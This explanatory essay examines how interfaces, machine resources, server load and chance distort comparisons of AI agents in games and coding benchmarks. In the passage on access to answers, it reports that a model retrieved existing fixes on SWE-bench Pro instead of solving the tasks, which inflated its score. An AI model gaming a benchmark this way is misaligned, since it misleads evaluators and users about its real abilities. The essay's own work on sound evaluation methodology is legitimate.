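Liang also reports that each win cost 27 times as much with Claude as with Grok. Claude cost about 10.6 times as much to run in total, and the rest of the difference comes from Grok having 2.6 times as many wins. Eighteen wins are too few to measure the win ratio well. Allowing for luck, the ratio of cost per win could be anywhere from about 10 to more than 70.

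The games were not independent, however. Between games, each model could edit two files, one describing its character and one containing notes on how to play, and it received both in later games. A useful note written after the third game could help in the remaining 27. All 30 games also took place on one map, although the starting positions were random. The series is closer to one long trial than to 30 separate ones, so the interval understates the true uncertainty. Grok may be better at this kind of game, or it may have happened to write notes that suited this map. Repeating the series several times on different maps, starting each time with empty files, would help to separate these explanations.

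### Different ways of entering a move

In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) had a language model play against itself to measure how much an interface can change a result. Lucca wrote a new two-player strategy game, hexfolk, and recorded the questions and expected answers before running the test games. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B wrote its moves as text, while the other chose a number from a list of legal moves. An invalid move ended that copy's turn.

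The copy with the list won 41 games, lost 5 and drew 4, equivalent to a lead of about 315 Elo points. Across the study's main batches, the first seat won 52.3% of 2,828 decided games, an advantage of about 16 Elo points. An evaluator who balanced the seats but gave two models different interfaces could therefore remove a small bias and leave one about 20 times as large.

The copy without the list lost because it could hardly act. In its games against two simple programs, 98% of its moves were invalid. Three quarters of those were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, which the prompt described as impossible.

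Invalid moves can hide an agent's playing strength, but this agent had little. Lucca had expected the copy with the list to beat a program that picks legal moves at random, but it won only 5 of 50 games and lost 37. The 41–5–4 result mostly reflects the ability to make valid moves.

The list also introduced a position effect. In a further test, a local copy of Llama chose the first option in 66% of its decisions, compared with 27% for a uniform choice. Shuffling the list raised the model's win rate against the random program from 4% to 18%. Lucca treats these rates as indistinguishable because their intervals overlap, but requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict test. Luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20, so the order of the list may well have mattered.

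The same interface can both help and hurt an agent. In Game Arena chess, models receive no list of legal moves, but they may retry up to three times after an invalid move. A fourth invalid move in a row loses the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, while the best Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2.

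Most of DeepSeek's games would have ended in a forfeit without retries, but none would have if it had been given a list of legal moves. DeepSeek's rating, 1,325 points below Gemini 3 Pro Preview's, therefore reflects both its choice of moves and its difficulty in finding legal ones.

Identical prompts do not guarantee equal conditions either, because some models may read a given format better than others. The Game Arena prompt gives each chess position in two notations because some early models had trouble with one of them.

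### Seeing the whole map

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each at the strategy game StarCraft II. Human players see one part of the map at a time and have to move a camera to look elsewhere. That version of AlphaStar could see everything within its units' sight at once, which probably made it look stronger than it would have been with the same camera restriction.

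MaNa then won a live game against a version that had to use a camera. The win is weak evidence about the value of the wider view, because it was a single game against a version with only a week of training. Later in 2019, DeepMind published a better test, in which a newer AlphaStar with a camera and tighter limits on how fast it could act ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official ladder. This result supported the broader claim that AlphaStar could play at a very high level, even though the first matches were unequal.

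### Server failures and missing baselines

An agent can also lose because of the servers it runs on. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk in nine-player Werewolf. When a model fails to give a valid answer, the game software substitutes a safe legal action. If this happens to the Witch, a village role that can save or poison players, the village may lose those powers for the night. If it happens to one of the three werewolves, the other two can still choose a victim. Overloaded servers could therefore make the village side look less skilled than it is.

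To test whether server load distorts results, Gao and colleagues raised the number of operations running at once from 4 to 32. No model requests failed in either condition, so failed requests cannot have affected the results. The village won 30% of 100 games under the heavier load and 39% of 200 under the lighter one. This 9-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance. However, the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect of load through some other route. Server load remains a risk to check for, although this study did not find that it distorted results.

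Their main result is missing a different control. Giving every agent a running estimate of who held which role raised the village's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0% over 200 paired games, a difference very unlikely to be due to luck. However, the agents without estimates used a prompt designed around the estimates, with only the estimates removed. If that prompt made them play worse than an ordinary one would have, the gain is overstated.

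Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not attribute the gain to the estimates themselves. They also found that the village won more often when only the werewolves had estimates (31.3%) than when only the village did (25.3%). That gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the simple explanation that the estimates help whichever side receives them.

### Machine resources and access to answers

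Machine resources affect scores on coding tests, where agents write and run programs. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Anthropic, 2026) found a gap of 6 percentage points on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark between the setups with the least and the most resources. According to ZenML's summary of the study, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Larger allowances made the test easier by helping agents solve tasks they could not solve before. Random variation can be as large as the gap between setups. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores from single runs of another coding benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Averaging repeated runs reduces that variation but does not remove the advantage of a larger machine.

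Access to information can inflate scores further. The coding-tool company Cursor found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. After Cursor sealed the record of past code changes and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

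Some of each drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. But open access had raised both scores and also made the two models look more alike, since Opus's lead grew from 12 points to 19 without it.

### Comparing models and comparing products

A reasonable objection is that evaluators should not remove these effects at all, because people use complete systems. A traveller whose flight is not booked is not helped by learning that the model reasoned well and the software failed. Anthropic's guidance on testing agents accordingly defines the outcome of such a task by whether the reservation exists in the database, whatever the agent reports. The research group Epoch AI argues that assessing frontier capabilities requires using leading products such as Claude Code, although this makes results harder to reproduce.

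On this view, each agent should play through the software its users would have, and crashes, timeouts and invalid moves should count against it. This is the right design for choosing a product, but it does not show which underlying model plays better, because a weaker model with better software could win. Lucca's two copies of Llama, for example, were very different products built on the same model. Comparing models requires giving each the same interface, time limits and machine resources, and preferably repeating the comparison with at least one other interface in case the first suits one model better.

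Counting crashes as losses can change which agent comes out ahead. Suppose agent A wins 60% of the games it completes against agent B, but A's software crashes in some games. If it crashes in 10% of games, A still wins 54% overall. If it crashes in more than one game in six, A wins less than half, and at 20% it wins only 48%. B is then the better choice for someone who cannot fix the crashes, and A for someone who can.

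An evaluator can serve both readers by publishing the overall win rate, the crash rate and the win rate in completed games. The last figure is too high if A crashes mostly in games it is losing.
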